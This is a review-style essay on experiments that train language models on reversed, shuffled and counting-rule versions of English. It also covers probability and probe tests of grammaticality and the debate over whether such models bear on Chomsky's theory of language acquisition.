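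*Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (2024) compared models trained forwards and backwards in eight languages, including Turkish, Vietnamese and Greek. The backward models' final loss, which is the average surprisal measured with natural logarithms, was 0.6% to 2.8% higher, making their perplexity about 2% to 7% higher. Mayer Martins and colleagues found a small difference in favor of reversed text, about 6% as large as the effect of a full shuffle. In most of the languages that Ziv and colleagues tested, reversed text was no harder than the original.

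In *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024) trained three sizes of GPT-2 on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers. They also trained matching models on the same papers with every letter in reverse order, so that "hub" became "buh". The backward models had their own tokeniser, trained on the reversed text.

They tested the models on 200 pairs of abstracts. Each pair contained a genuine abstract and a version that neuroscientists had rewritten to report a different result. The abstract with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice. Backward models did as well as forward ones, and the largest model of each kind beat the average of 171 human experts.

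Critics of language models have cited this as evidence that models can't tell possible languages from impossible ones. *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) describes the finding as a failure to distinguish normal from reversed English. But the backward models had significantly higher perplexities at all three sizes, both on new papers and on the test abstracts. The benchmark measures whether a model has learned facts about neuroscience, which it can do from text that it predicts slightly less well.

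The experiment does support Luo and colleagues' broader point that a transformer can extract useful patterns from text no child could learn to read fluently. They suggest that the backward models had higher perplexity because of how languages developed. Speakers and listeners process words in one direction under time pressure, so languages may have become easier to predict in that direction.

A much larger effect of reversal appears in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, by Wang and Ma. They trained GPT-2 small on the same collection of English as Kallini's team and on a set of 10,000 simple generated sentences, such as "The girl is given cats". Besides reversal, they tested the odd-even rule for placing "not". These are the final losses:

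| Training text | Ordinary English | "Not" placed by counting | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 simple sentences | 0.83 | 1.63 | 1.81 |
| About 100 million words | 2.81 | 2.73 | 3.54 |

On the larger text, the loss for reversed English corresponds to about twice the perplexity of ordinary English. This doubling is hard to believe because Jia and colleagues found a difference of only about 1% for GPT-2 when they reversed the same kind of text. Wang and Ma trained one model per condition and warn that their results need repeating. The loss for the reversed text in particular fluctuated a lot during training.

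The counting rule doubled the loss on the simple sentences but made almost no difference on the larger text. Wang and Ma suggest that more data helps a model overcome some violations of grammar. Sentence length may also have contributed, since the rule adds only one word, which affects the average loss less in a long sentence. The comparison also lacks the matched control that Kallini and Ziv used for their markers, because the ordinary sentences had no extra "not".

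Wang and Ma also trained LSTMs, the older type of network used in Mitchell and Bowers's 2020 experiment, and again found little difference between ordinary and altered English. The type of network may explain part of the disagreement between the earliest experiment and the later ones, although Someya and colleagues found that LSTMs do worse when neighbouring words are less predictable from each other.

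### Larger models

All of these experiments used small models. Jia and colleagues tested whether larger ones narrow the gap, using GPT-2, two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.2 and five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. They measured how much higher a model's perplexity was on each altered English than on its control. For GPT-2, the control for the fixed shuffle had a perplexity of 23.24 and the shuffle itself had 36.79:

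(36.79 − 23.24) / 23.24 = 0.583, or 58.3%

For the largest Qwen model the perplexities were 2.47 and 2.89, a gap of 17.0%. These are the gaps for five of the eight models, with the number of parameters in billions:

| Altered English | GPT-2 (0.1) | Llama 3.2 (1) | Llama 3.2 (3) | Qwen2.5 (0.5) | Qwen2.5 (14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 83.9% | 88.2% | 91.8% | 33.6% | 39.3% |
| Fixed shuffle | 58.3% | 39.3% | 36.6% | 21.8% | 17.0% |
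| Even-odd shuffle | 30.3% | 17.0% | 15.0% | 13.3% | 10.1% |
| Marker four words after the verb | 32.9% | 14.5% | 13.2% | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| Partial reversal | 9.9% | 7.6% | 6.9% | 5.5% | 2.9% |
| Full reversal | 1.1% | −0.5% | −0.5% | not reported | not reported |

GPT-2 had little difficulty with full reversal, and Llama had none. The gaps for the other reversible alterations are smaller in the larger models. The gap for random shuffles doesn't shrink with model size, and it grows within both the Llama and Qwen families. This makes sense because a better model gains more on ordinary English, where word order helps, than on shuffled text, where it doesn't.

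Jia and colleagues attribute the smaller gaps to scale. They argue that small models depend on grammar, while large ones rely more on meaning, which a reversible alteration leaves intact. Their evidence is that disabling parts of each model, one layer at a time, raised perplexity less in the larger models. But larger models usually have more layers, so disabling parts of one layer should matter less whatever the model relies on.

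A simpler explanation for most of the pattern is that the Llama and Qwen models already knew English. By Jia and colleagues' count, the Llama models had trained on about 9 trillion tokens and the Qwen models on about 18 trillion, thousands of times more than GPT-2. They were then trained on about 10 million words of altered text. Because they already knew English, they only had to learn how the altered language differed from it, as an English-speaking adult does with Pig Latin.

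This explanation fits the figures for individual families better than scale does. All the Qwen models had the same amount of earlier training, so comparing them shows roughly what size contributes. From 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, the gap for the fixed shuffle stayed at about 22%, and only the 14-billion model did better. The gap was 58.3% for GPT-2 but 21.8% for the smallest Qwen, which is only about four times larger. The smallest Qwen also had a smaller gap than a Llama model six times its size. The families also differ in tokenisers and training texts, so comparisons between them are confounded, but size alone can't explain the results.

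*Reverse Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that when a model trained on ordinary text was then trained on reversed text, its loss was high at first but dropped within a few steps. A model learning a language from scratch doesn't improve that quickly, so this one was probably reusing what it had already learned. Its loss remained higher on reversed text than on ordinary text, which the study attributes to the earlier training having run in only one direction.

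The Qwen scores also look too low. Randomly shuffling a nine-token sentence adds about two bits of uncertainty per token, so no model can average a perplexity below about 4 on such sentences, and this minimum rises with sentence length. The largest Qwen model scored 3.44 on the random shuffle. Unless the test sentences were very short, the average probably included tokens that are trivial to predict, such as the padding that brings short sentences up to a common length. Including them would make every gap in the Qwen columns look smaller than it was.

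Chomsky's claim is about acquiring a first language, so testing it at scale would mean training a model with billions of parameters from random starting values on altered text alone. If the gaps stayed small, that would be strong evidence that large transformers learn these languages about as easily as English. The experiments by Jia and colleagues show only that a model fluent in English can adapt to a systematically altered version of it with little difficulty.

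## Whether a trained model's probabilities mark the limits of grammar

The experiments with altered English measure how well a model learns a new language. Researchers can also test whether a model already trained on English treats grammatical and ungrammatical sentences differently. They usually look at the probability the model gives each sentence, but linguists disagree about how to interpret these probabilities.

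### Comparing two sentences

A minimal pair consists of two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, so that one is acceptable and the other isn't:

- She does not drink milk anymore.
- She drinks milk anymore.

The researcher adds up the surprisal of the words in each sentence, and the model passes if the acceptable sentence has the lower total. The method doesn't require asking the model a question, so it also works on models that have only been pretrained.

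The milk example comes from *BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), a set of more than 12,000 sentence pairs in 33 languages. It tests words such as "anymore" and "ever", which usually need a "not" or a similar word nearby. "Ever" can also follow "few" or "if", but not "some", so "Few of them ever saw her again" is fine, while "Some of them ever saw her again" is not. To get such pairs right, a model has to treat the logical words differently.

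Twelve multilingual models chose the right sentence in 98% to 99% of the English pairs. A simple program that predicts each word from the previous four was right in 62%, so the models weren't relying only on short, familiar phrases. The models did worse in some other languages, averaging 89% in Dutch.

The method depends on native speakers agreeing that one sentence is good and the other bad. Reviewers rejected 30% of the English pairs they checked for *BLiMPPI*, though the models had unusually strong preferences, right or wrong, on most of the pairs in that sample. Güven and colleagues then corrected or removed the faulty pairs. Checking pairs with a language model would be cheaper, but *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) warns that the checker belongs to the same family as the models being tested.

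### Why not just ask the model?

In 2023, Dentella, Günther and Leivada asked several models whether 80 English sentences were grammatically correct. They concluded that the models tended to say "yes" and couldn't tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Hu, Mahowald and colleagues replied in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (2024) that this question also tests whether a model knows what "grammatically correct" means, though a person can speak a language well without being able to explain its rules.

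They instead wrote a counterpart for each sentence and compared the models' probabilities for the two. The models scored at or near 100% on every construction except centre embedding, in which clauses sit inside one another, as in "The rat that the cat that the dog chased bit died". People got only 47.1% of those sentences right.

The probabilities also tracked human judgements. The more improbable a sentence was compared with its counterpart, the less likely people were to accept it, with correlations of −0.74 and −0.67 for two older OpenAI models. These correlations are better evidence than accuracy that the models resemble people, because people didn't always agree with the answer key. For example, 43% of them accepted "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the key counted as ungrammatical.

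When Hu and colleagues gave the models the same prompt as the human participants, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 agreed with the answer key more often than people did. As with the syllogisms and the card test, a higher score did not mean a closer match to people.

### Separating the message from its form

Probability and grammaticality are different. "The moons emerge" is grammatical, but people rarely talk about more than one moon, and GPT-2 assigns it a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge".

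Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain this by splitting a sentence's probability into two parts. One is how likely anyone is to want to express that message, and the other is whether the speaker makes a grammatical error in expressing it. In simplified form:

log P(grammatical sentence) ≈ log P(message)

log P(ungrammatical version) ≈ log P(message) + log P(error)

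The message appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a researcher compares two versions of the same message. Suppose that one message has a probability of 1 in 1,000, another has a probability of 1 in 1,000,000, and a particular error occurs once in 100 attempts:

| | Common message | Rare message |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| With the error | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000,000 |

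For each message, the grammatical version is 100 times as probable as the ungrammatical one. But the ungrammatical version of the common message is still ten times as probable as the grammatical version of the rare one, so no single probability cut-off separates the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones.

Hu and colleagues tested this account on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. The two sentences in a pair tended to be probable or improbable together, as they should be if they share a message. Differences in probability within pairs also correlated with differences in human ratings. GPT-2 and Llama 3-70B assigned the grammatical sentence a higher probability in about 80% of English pairs. But when all the sentences were pooled, even scores adjusted for length and word frequency ranked a random grammatical sentence above a random ungrammatical one at most 75%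 of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Leivada and colleagues argued in 2024 that if probability revealed grammatical knowledge, some threshold should separate good sentences from bad ones. Hu and colleagues' account answers this objection, because even a perfect predictor of what people write would have no such threshold. But their account doesn't establish that a model's preference for one sentence in a pair comes from a grammatical rule, since that wording might have been more common in the training data.

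### Cold water and cold laptops

*Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, by Leivada, Montero and colleagues, widens the comparison. It tests whether ungrammatical sentences look different from sentences that are odd for other reasons. Leivada and colleagues used eight open models with up to 32 billion parameters. They took 50 ordinary sentences, such as "John was craving a glass of cold water", and changed the ending in four ways:

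| New ending | What is wrong with it | Predicted rise in surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| cold beer | nothing, but the phrase is less common | smallest |
| cold tears | a strange thing to crave, though drinkable | small |
| cold laptops | nobody can drink a laptop | medium |
| water cold | the word order is ungrammatical | largest |

If surprisal marked the limits of grammar, "water cold" should have stood out. It didn't. In every model, the endings like "cold beer" were about as predictable as the originals, and all three kinds of faulty ending were much more surprising. But the ungrammatical endings were not the most surprising. These figures show how much more surprising the other two kinds were than the reversed word order:

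| Model | "Cold tears" minus "water cold" | "Cold laptops" minus "water cold" |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | −0.19 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.54 | 3.72 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.59 | 3.65 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.94 | 3.78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.02 | 2.33 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.27 | 3.82 |
| OLMo 3.1-32B | 0.96 | 3.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 2.25 | 4.75 |

The "tears" sentences differed significantly from the ungrammatical ones only in the DeepSeek model, where they were more surprising. The "laptops" sentences were significantly more surprising than the ungrammatical ones in all eight models. Leivada and colleagues conclude that researchers can't determine a model's knowledge of syntax from probability differences alone.

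A single surprisal score can't show whether a sentence is grammatical, because a high score may come from a broken rule or from a bizarre idea. But this doesn't mean that models fail to represent the difference. A model could give both kinds of sentence the same score and still process them differently internally.

Hu and colleagues' account also makes sense of the ranking. "Cold laptops" is grammatical but expresses a wish that nobody has, while "water cold" is an ungrammatical way to express an ordinary wish, so even a perfect text predictor might well give "cold laptops" the lower probability. The original minimal-pair test compares only "cold water" with "water cold", and all eight models assigned much higher surprisal, on average, to the ungrammatical version.

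The reversed ending may also be a mild violation. "Water" is easy to predict after "John was craving a glass of", so the violation begins only at "cold". Adjectives normally follow nouns in Spanish and other Romance languages, as in "agua fría", and Leivada and colleagues acknowledge that models trained on several languages may have carried this pattern over into English. They also note that they tested only one kind of grammatical violation.

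The Spanish order raises a larger problem for what the experiment can show about impossible languages. Leivada and colleagues call an expression impossible if it breaks the rules of the language being tested, here English, even if children could acquire a language that allowed it. Millions of children have acquired languages in which the adjective follows the noun, so "water cold" tests knowledge of English, not the limits of human language.

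### Looking for grammaticality inside the model

If a model encodes whether a sentence is grammatical but mixes this with other information when it computes probabilities, the distinction might still be detectable in its internal activations. Researchers look for it with a linear probe, a simple classifier that combines a sentence's activations into one score.

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained probes on 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books, along with copies they had damaged by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They then tested the probes on BLiMP, a collection of 67,000 English minimal pairs. When they pooled the sentences, the models' probabilities ranked a grammatical sentence above an ungrammatical one 58% to 62% of the time, and the probes' scores did so 71% to 79% of the time. The probes did worse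 than probability at telling plausible sentences, such as "The actor won the award", from implausible ones, such as "The actor won the battle", so they were not just measuring how expected a sentence was.

The probes' gains over probability were uneven for the logical words. On pairs testing words like "ever", the six models gave the right sentence the higher probability 67% to 72% of the time, while the probes identified it 80% to 91% of the time. On pairs testing quantifiers, the probes clearly beat probability in some models but not in others, and did slightly worse in OLMo 2-7B. These probability scores are much lower than those Güven and colleagues found, perhaps partly because they altered real sentences, whereas BLiMP builds its sentences from templates.

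Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, used an even simpler probe on 25 models:

direction = average activations of grammatical sentences − average activations of ungrammatical sentences

The probe classifies a new sentence as grammatical if its activations, after centring, point more towards this direction than away from it. To check that the probe wasn't detecting probability, Li and Kim built some probes from improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that tracked probability should have failed, but average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points in any model.

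The probes also worked on nonsensical sentences, the case closest to "cold laptops". They separated grammatical from ungrammatical nonsense almost as well as they did with sensible sentences, scoring about one point lower on average. This is direct evidence against the idea that models treat every kind of oddity alike.

The evidence has limits. Probes built from example sentences in linguistics publications worked on 94% of BLiMP's 67 datasets for Qwen3-14B, but on only 13% for the smallest model. Even in the five strongest models, the successful probes classified about 67% of English sentences correctly. A probe can also show that information is present in a model, but not whether the model uses it to choose words, a causal question that Li and Kim leave to later work.

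### Repairing scrambled sentences

Mohammadi and colleagues used another method to study models' grasp of word order, which was to have Kallini's GPT-2 models repair sentences. None of these models had first learned ordinary English. Each then trained on 100,000 scrambled sentences paired with their originals. One set came from conversations and averaged about 12 words a sentence, and the other came from books and averaged about 40. The researchers repeated each run with five random seeds.

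Longer sentences helped with two kinds of scrambling and ruined performance on the third:

| Scrambling | Short sentences restored exactly | Long sentences restored exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Partial reversal | 29% | 52% |
| Shuffling within windows of three | 17% | 25% |
| Full shuffle | 23% | 1% |

Some of the collapse comes from the task itself, since a full shuffle follows no rule and a longer sentence has far more possible orders, several of which may be good English. In partial reversal, however, a marker shows where the reversed part begins, so a short program could restore every sentence. The model failed on most of the short sentences, so it hadn't fully learned the rule.

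The results for long sentences fit Mohammadi and colleagues' claim about locality better than those for short ones, since a full shuffle scatters the words of a long sentence much more widely than the other two changes do. But the models' earlier training also differed. The one trained on fully shuffled text had seen almost no useful word order before the repair task began, so its poor results may partly reflect its earlier difficulty in learning.

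Mohammadi and colleagues also measured how far each word stood from the word it depended on grammatically. The average distance was 2.49 positions in the original short sentences but 2.28 in the sentences the model had repaired after local shuffling. They interpret this as a built-in preference for short links, like the one found across human languages. The evidence for a general preference is weak, because repairs of partial reversals and of long sentences came close to the distance in the original sentences.

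A natural average distance can be misleading. When the model repaired the fully shuffled long sentences, the average distance was about 3.20, close to the originals' 3.16, but the repairs shared few grammatical links with the originals (a score of 0.14 out of 1). Mohammadi and colleagues describe these repairs as fluent English that isn't the original sentence, but their own perplexity scores cast doubt on the fluency. An ordinary GPT-2 gave the original text a perplexity of 129, the repaired partial reversals 152, the repaired local shuffles 204 and the repaired full shuffles 1,398.

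## Whether language models bear on linguistic theory and human cognition

Researchers who accept the same experimental results still disagree about whether language models matter to the study of human language. Some think the models are irrelevant, and others think their success refutes Chomsky's theory of how children learn language. Much of the argument took place in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, where *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) took a position between these two. Twenty-five commentaries accompanied the article, and Futrell and Mahowald replied to them in April 2026.

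### The sceptical argument

The sceptics' argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A theory of human language must describe every language that a child can acquire and exclude those that no child can.
2. There are languages that no child can acquire, such as those with rules based on counting words.
3. Language models learn such languages.
4. Therefore, language models are not a theory of human language.

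Chomsky and colleagues relied on this argument in their 2023 essay. Moro, Greco and Cappa wrote that year that models "learn impossible grammars just as well as human grammars", a claim that Chemla and Nefdt discuss in *No Such Thing as a General Learner*. Bolhuis, Moro, Crain and Fong, in *Large language models are not about natural language*, conclude that linguists can learn nothing from the models about how children acquire language. Bowers and Mitchell argue that if a model succeeds with an impossible language, this falsifies the model as an account of human learning.

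The first premise states a long-standing goal of Chomsky's school. According to Hunter, the goal is to find a device that can describe all and only the languages a typical child can acquire. Limiting the possible languages in this way would explain how children learn from little evidence and why languages resemble each other.

Existing grammatical theories may not meet the demanding standard of ruling out impossible languages either. Futrell and Mahowald point out that Minimalist Grammars, a formal version of Chomsky's recent approach, can generate the word strings that some supposedly unnatural rules produce. A defender could reply that a grammar also gives each sentence a structure, and that these strings would need bizarre structures. But the theory would then have to explain separately why children avoid those structures.

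There is little direct evidence for the second premise. Bolhuis and colleagues cite Chomsky's view that children can't acquire rules based on word order alone, along with brain scans of adults. But Musso's adult learners mastered the counting rule they were taught. Futrell and Mahowald call the evidence for hard limits "limited and ambiguous", though they understate it. They write that Christopher seems to have learned Epun's impossible word orders, although he never mastered its past tense. The premise is still plausible, because no known language has such rules. But Janarthan and colleagues suggest that some languages may instead be missing because speakers couldn't produce them well enough to pass them on.

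The third premise could mean that models learn impossible languages as easily as real ones, or only that they can learn them. The stronger claim is false for the fixed shuffles, which were harder for small transformers to learn in three of the four main studies. But the argument needs only the weaker claim, which is true of reversed English and, with a modest disadvantage, of the counting rules. If children can't acquire a counting rule at all, a model that acquires it a little slowly doesn't have the same limit.

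If the first two premises are true, a transformer isn't a theory of which languages children can acquire. Bolhuis and colleagues claim that linguists can therefore learn nothing from it, but that doesn't follow. Futrell and Mahowald compare the situation to flight, where the same aerodynamics constrains a bird's wing and an aeroplane's wing even though the two are very different.

Sceptics also point to how much text the models need. A child hears roughly seven to ten million words a year, while a large model trains on trillions. Bowers and Mitchell think the models need so much because they lack children's innate biases. If so, building suitable biases into a model should reduce the amount it needs, but they report that one attempt, by McCoy and Griffiths in 2025, helped little. Futrell and Mahowald report that building phrase structure into networks helps somewhat but leaves most of the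 gap between models and children. Either the researchers built in the wrong biases, or grammatical knowledge isn't the main thing the models lack.

The energy comparison is weaker. Bolhuis and colleagues contrast the human brain's 20 watts with the 70 megawatts that one company needs to run 100,000 chips, but linguists mostly work with much smaller models. Futrell and Mahowald estimate that training one of these at home uses about 36 cents' worth of electricity.

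### The case that models refute Chomsky

Piantadosi reached the opposite conclusion in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (2023). He notes that the models handle agreement and pronouns, produce coherent passages, and score above 90% on questions that require knowledge of the world, such as what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large". No formal theory of grammar covers all of this, so the models are well ahead if linguists judge a theory by how much of people's language it accounts for.

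The psychologist Ben Ambridge, who says he would uninvent language models if he could, makes a narrower point in a commentary on the article. He calls them an existence proof that a learner can acquire grammar without starting from abstract rules and categories. In 1979, Steven Pinker argued that a learner that relied on which words appear in the same positions would make absurd mistakes. From "They must fish", "They eat fish" and "They eat rabbits", it would conclude that "They must rabbits" is also English. Language models learn from patterns of this kind and don't make that mistake.

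Language models show that grammar can be learned from text, which counts strongly against the claim that it is unlearnable without innate categories. It doesn't follow that children learn as the models do, especially since the models need far more language input than children do.

Another objection is that a flexible enough system can imitate anything. Ptolemy's astronomy could match a planet's path to any accuracy by adding more circles, so a close match revealed little about why planets move as they do. If neural networks were equally flexible, their success with English would be just as uninformative. The training experiments suggest that they are less flexible than that, because GPT-2 does much worse when a rule scatters neighbouring words. But the objection has some force for rules that keep neighbouring words together, since GPT-2 learned several unnatural rules of this kind almost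 as well as English.

### Why no learner is neutral

Chemla and Nefdt argue that every learner prefers some kinds of language to others, although people on both sides of the debate sometimes describe language models as general learners with no such preference. Any collection of sentences fits many different languages, including one that contains only those sentences, so a learner without preferences would have no reason to go beyond what it had already seen. Piantadosi agrees on this point.

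Different kinds of network also generalize differently. Chemla and Nefdt cite an experiment by Kharitonov and Chaabouni in which several kinds of network learned from examples that fit two rules. Transformers followed the rule based on hierarchical structure, while LSTMs without attention followed the one based on linear order.

Chemla and Nefdt's more original argument concerns where a model's preferences come from. Companies and universities have tried a huge number of designs and kept the ones that did best on language tests, which Chemla and Nefdt compare to natural selection. Training adapts one network to its text, while selection adapts the designs to language over many years. So the success of a design that people chose because it was good at language can't show that language can be learned without a bias towards it. Showing that would require picking learners at random from those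 without such a bias and finding that they learn as people do. Chemla and Nefdt know of no attempt to do this.

This weakens Piantadosi's case. It also helps explain why models learn some languages that people may be unable to learn, since developers selected designs for learning the languages people use, not for failing to learn languages that no one speaks.

Chemla and Nefdt add that a model trained on ordinary English may learn an impossible language as a side effect. Researchers have found strings of words, called autoprompts, that look like nonsense to people but make a model name a country's capital more reliably than "The capital city of France is" does. Chemla and Nefdt describe these strings as part of a "secret language" that the model has learned along with English.

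Autoprompts are evidence that models generalise differently from people, but "language" may be the wrong word for them. Researchers find them by searching for inputs that trigger a particular answer, and a system that accepts any string of words has to respond to nonsense somehow. Chemla and Nefdt acknowledge that such strings may exist almost by design. The evidence for a second language would be stronger if the strings combined in regular ways to express new meanings.

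### Futrell and Mahowald's middle position

Futrell and Mahowald treat language models as model systems, not as replacements for linguistic theory. Scientists can take the models apart and experiment on them in ways that would be impossible with people. Futrell and Mahowald think the main lesson so far is that the biases that make learning possible may be softer and less specific to language than Chomsky's school assumed.

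The two rules for "not" from the English example at the start of the debate show the difference between hard and soft biases. One puts "not" after the auxiliary verb, and the other after the third word. Suppose a learner starts out thinking that the auxiliary rule is 99 times as likely. A learner who follows the laws of probability would update this belief as follows:

new odds of the counting rule = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the counting rule is true / probability of the evidence if the auxiliary rule is true)

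Short sentences fit both rules equally well, so the odds stay at 1 to 99. If the learner then hears longer sentences that are each ten times as probable under the counting rule, the odds are about even (100 to 99) after two of them and about 10 to 1 in favour of counting after three. This learner has a soft bias, whereas a learner with a hard bias starts with odds of zero, which no evidence can change.

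Both learners would acquire English equally well, because English never provides the longer sentences that favour counting. Children's success in learning the auxiliary rule therefore doesn't show which kind of bias they have. GPT-2 behaves like the first learner, since it learned the counting rules with only a modest disadvantage.

Research on large networks has also weakened a traditional argument for hard limits. Many researchers assumed that a learner with too many options would memorise its examples and fail on new ones. As a network grows, its error on new examples first falls and then rises, as they expected. But in the late 2010s researchers found that the error can fall again when the network becomes much larger, a pattern called double descent. Very large networks could memorise all their examples, but training tends to lead them to simple solutions that also work on new ones. Futrell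 and Mahowald accept that children might still have hard limits, but they argue that learning doesn't require them.

One of the biases Futrell and Mahowald discuss directly affects "not". Neural networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly. Repeated negation breaks this pattern because each extra "not" reverses the meaning, so someone who is "not not wearing a tie" is wearing one. To interpret a long string of "not"s, a listener has to work out whether their number is odd or even. Transformers can represent this rule but rarely learn it in training, because a small change to the parameters destroys it. People also find such sentences hard and seldom use them. Futrell and Mahowald suggest that people and models may share a bias against rules of this kind.

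### The reply to the commentaries

In their reply, Futrell and Mahowald focus on a line of reasoning that they call the String Statistics Strawman:

1. Language is a system that generates sentences from structured representations.
2. Language models are statistical models trained on strings of words.
3. Chomsky showed in 1957 that the statistics of word strings aren't enough to describe such a system.
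4. Therefore, language models don't model language.

They reject the inference to the conclusion. Chomsky's argument targeted simple models that predict the next word from the previous few. A system trained on strings can represent more than strings, just as children who learn from sounds end up knowing more than sounds.

Bolhuis and colleagues reason in roughly this way when they contrast the "probabilistic nature" of models with the mind's ability to build hierarchical structures. But a system can be both probabilistic and hierarchical. For example, a grammar could form a noun phrase from "the" plus a noun 80% of the time, and from two noun phrases joined by "near" the other 20%. This grammar assigns probabilities and also generates nested phrases, such as "the cat near the dog near the house".

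Whether actual models learn such structures is an empirical question. Futrell and Mahowald cite experiments by Ahuja and colleagues, who trained networks on English-like text in which every verb came right after its subject, so the networks could have learned that a verb agrees with the nearest noun. Instead, they preferred "The key to the cabinets is on the table" to the version with "are". Other networks have learned rules based on word order, so the outcome depends on a network's design and training. The reply also doesn't answer the sceptics' other arguments, such as the one about how much text the models need.

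Futrell and Mahowald describe a second mistake, the As Good As It Gets Assumption, which is treating the failures of today's models as permanent. Ármannsson, Nowenstein and Sigurðsson give a possible example in their commentary on Icelandic. They tested a pattern in which adjectives agree in gender with a noun. Native speakers accepted 99% of the correct sentences and 0.3% of the incorrect ones. The best model available in 2024 scored 57%, and nearly all the others did worse than chance. The models had probably seen far more Icelandic than any child hears.

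Futrell and Mahowald accept that such failures are real and call for more work on languages other than English. Later models may well do better, so we can't assume the failures are permanent, but successes that haven't happened yet can't count as evidence. The Icelandic result is good evidence that the models of 2024 learned less than children do, despite having far more data.

The philosophical question in these exchanges is why two very different systems should learn language in similar ways. Futrell and Mahowald rely on the contravariance principle, the idea that a hard problem with many constraints has few solutions, so different systems are likely to arrive at the same one. The commentator Philip Resnik doubts that this applies to language, which breaks down into separate problems, each with several possible solutions. He imagines aliens who learn to write by reading every text on Earth,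 and asks why their brains should work like ours. Futrell and Mahowald reply that scientists should study the aliens anyway, because the differences would also be informative. Their reply gives a good reason to study language models, but it doesn't show that people and models use the same methods.

### Models as stand-ins and as instruments

Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, suggest that a language model can help test a theory of the human mind without being one itself. It can stand in for a theory on which children have few biases specific to language, though such a theory may differ from current models in important ways.

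They propose using these stand-ins to test whether a theory explains how a learner acquires a pattern from a given body of text. If a model learns a grammatical pattern from as much English as a child hears, the pattern can be learned without a strong linguistic bias. If a model fails despite seeing far more text, that is some evidence against the theory, although the model may just be a poor learner.

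They also propose asking what the theory predicts about differences between the world's languages. If a learner without linguistic biases learns a pattern found in no language as easily as a common one, the theory needs another explanation for why the first is missing. This makes the sceptics' third premise a useful finding, and not necessarily a sign that the model fails as a theory of children. If a model learns word hop easily, that may be evidence that a child without linguistic biases would too, in which case something else must explain why no language has it.

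This method works only if the stand-in is close to neutral. Chemla is an author of both this proposal and the paper with Nefdt, which argues that years of selection have adapted the models to language. Ziv and colleagues describe the theories as only "relatively" neutral. Selection makes a model's success harder to interpret, because biases that its developers built in unintentionally may have helped it succeed.

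Kallini and Potts want to use the models to find out which languages are possible. They suggest a cycle of four steps:

1. Collect clear examples of possible and impossible languages.
2. Train models on matched pairs of them.
3. Work out what biases the models have, and state explicitly how these might correspond to human biases.
4. Change the models so that they separate the two groups better, and start again.

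They value a model's failures as much as its successes, because a mismatch shows where the model's biases differ from people's. Once a model separates the clear cases well, they might use it to judge unclear ones. They also suggest that learning a language is a matter of degree for people as well as models, which would change what "impossible" means.

The fourth step carries a risk that Chemla and Nefdt identify in a related case. If researchers adjust a model until it produces a certain result, they can no longer cite that result as evidence of how learning naturally works. A model tuned to reject counting rules will reject them regardless of why children do. Testing the tuned model on kinds of language not used in the tuning would reduce this problem. The value of the test would also depend on whether the first list of impossible languages was right, and the evidence from people is thin.

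### Competence and performance

Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker knows of a language, from performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. An English speaker may lose track of "The rat that the cat that the dog chased bit died" because the sentence overloads memory. The same person still understands relative clauses and can work out the sentence with a pencil and some time.

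Callegari and Simonsen (2026), in *Rethinking Linguistic Tests for Large Language Models*, argue that this distinction makes many tests of models misleading. Linguists designed the tests to reveal human competence, assuming that the test taker learned language as people do. Models learn differently, so the same score need not reflect the same knowledge. Callegari and Simonsen still think tests can usefully measure what models do. Leivada, Dentella and Günther (2024), in *Evaluating the language abilities of humans vs large language models*, similarly warn against treating success at one task as a sign of the broader ability it would indicate in a person.

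Futrell and Mahowald reply that nobody observes competence directly, even in people. Linguists infer it from performance, including people's judgements of sentences, and could make similar inferences about models. One way is to separate the information stored in a model from the part that turns it into an answer. This reply answers the claim that models can't, in principle, have competence, but tests designed for people still need further checks before they can be considered valid for models.

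One way to check whether a suspected obstacle is causing a mistake is to remove it. Just as pencil and paper should help a person whose mistake comes from limited memory, reasoning first should help a model whose mistake comes from answering too quickly. It did help DeepSeek V4 Flash on problems about "must". But improvement doesn't always show that the model already knew the word's ordinary meaning. Reasoning moves many models towards the literal reading of "some", and they may be drawing on logic they learned from textbooks.

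Lupyan's commentary *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) notes that models with only pretraining seem unable to judge whether a sentence is grammatical when asked, even though their probabilities show that they have this knowledge. Lupyan also calls it unscientific to judge models by how well they fit one particular theory of language, and warns that doing so could further isolate many linguists from the other language sciences.

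### Knowing the forms and drawing the inferences

In 2024, Mahowald and colleagues proposed a different distinction, between formal and functional competence, which Morosi and colleagues later applied to conditionals. Formal competence covers a language's rules, while functional competence also draws on reasoning, knowledge of facts and an understanding of other people. Mahowald and colleagues based the distinction partly on brain research. Some people who lose most of their language after a stroke can still solve logic problems, which suggests that language and logic depend on different parts of the brain.

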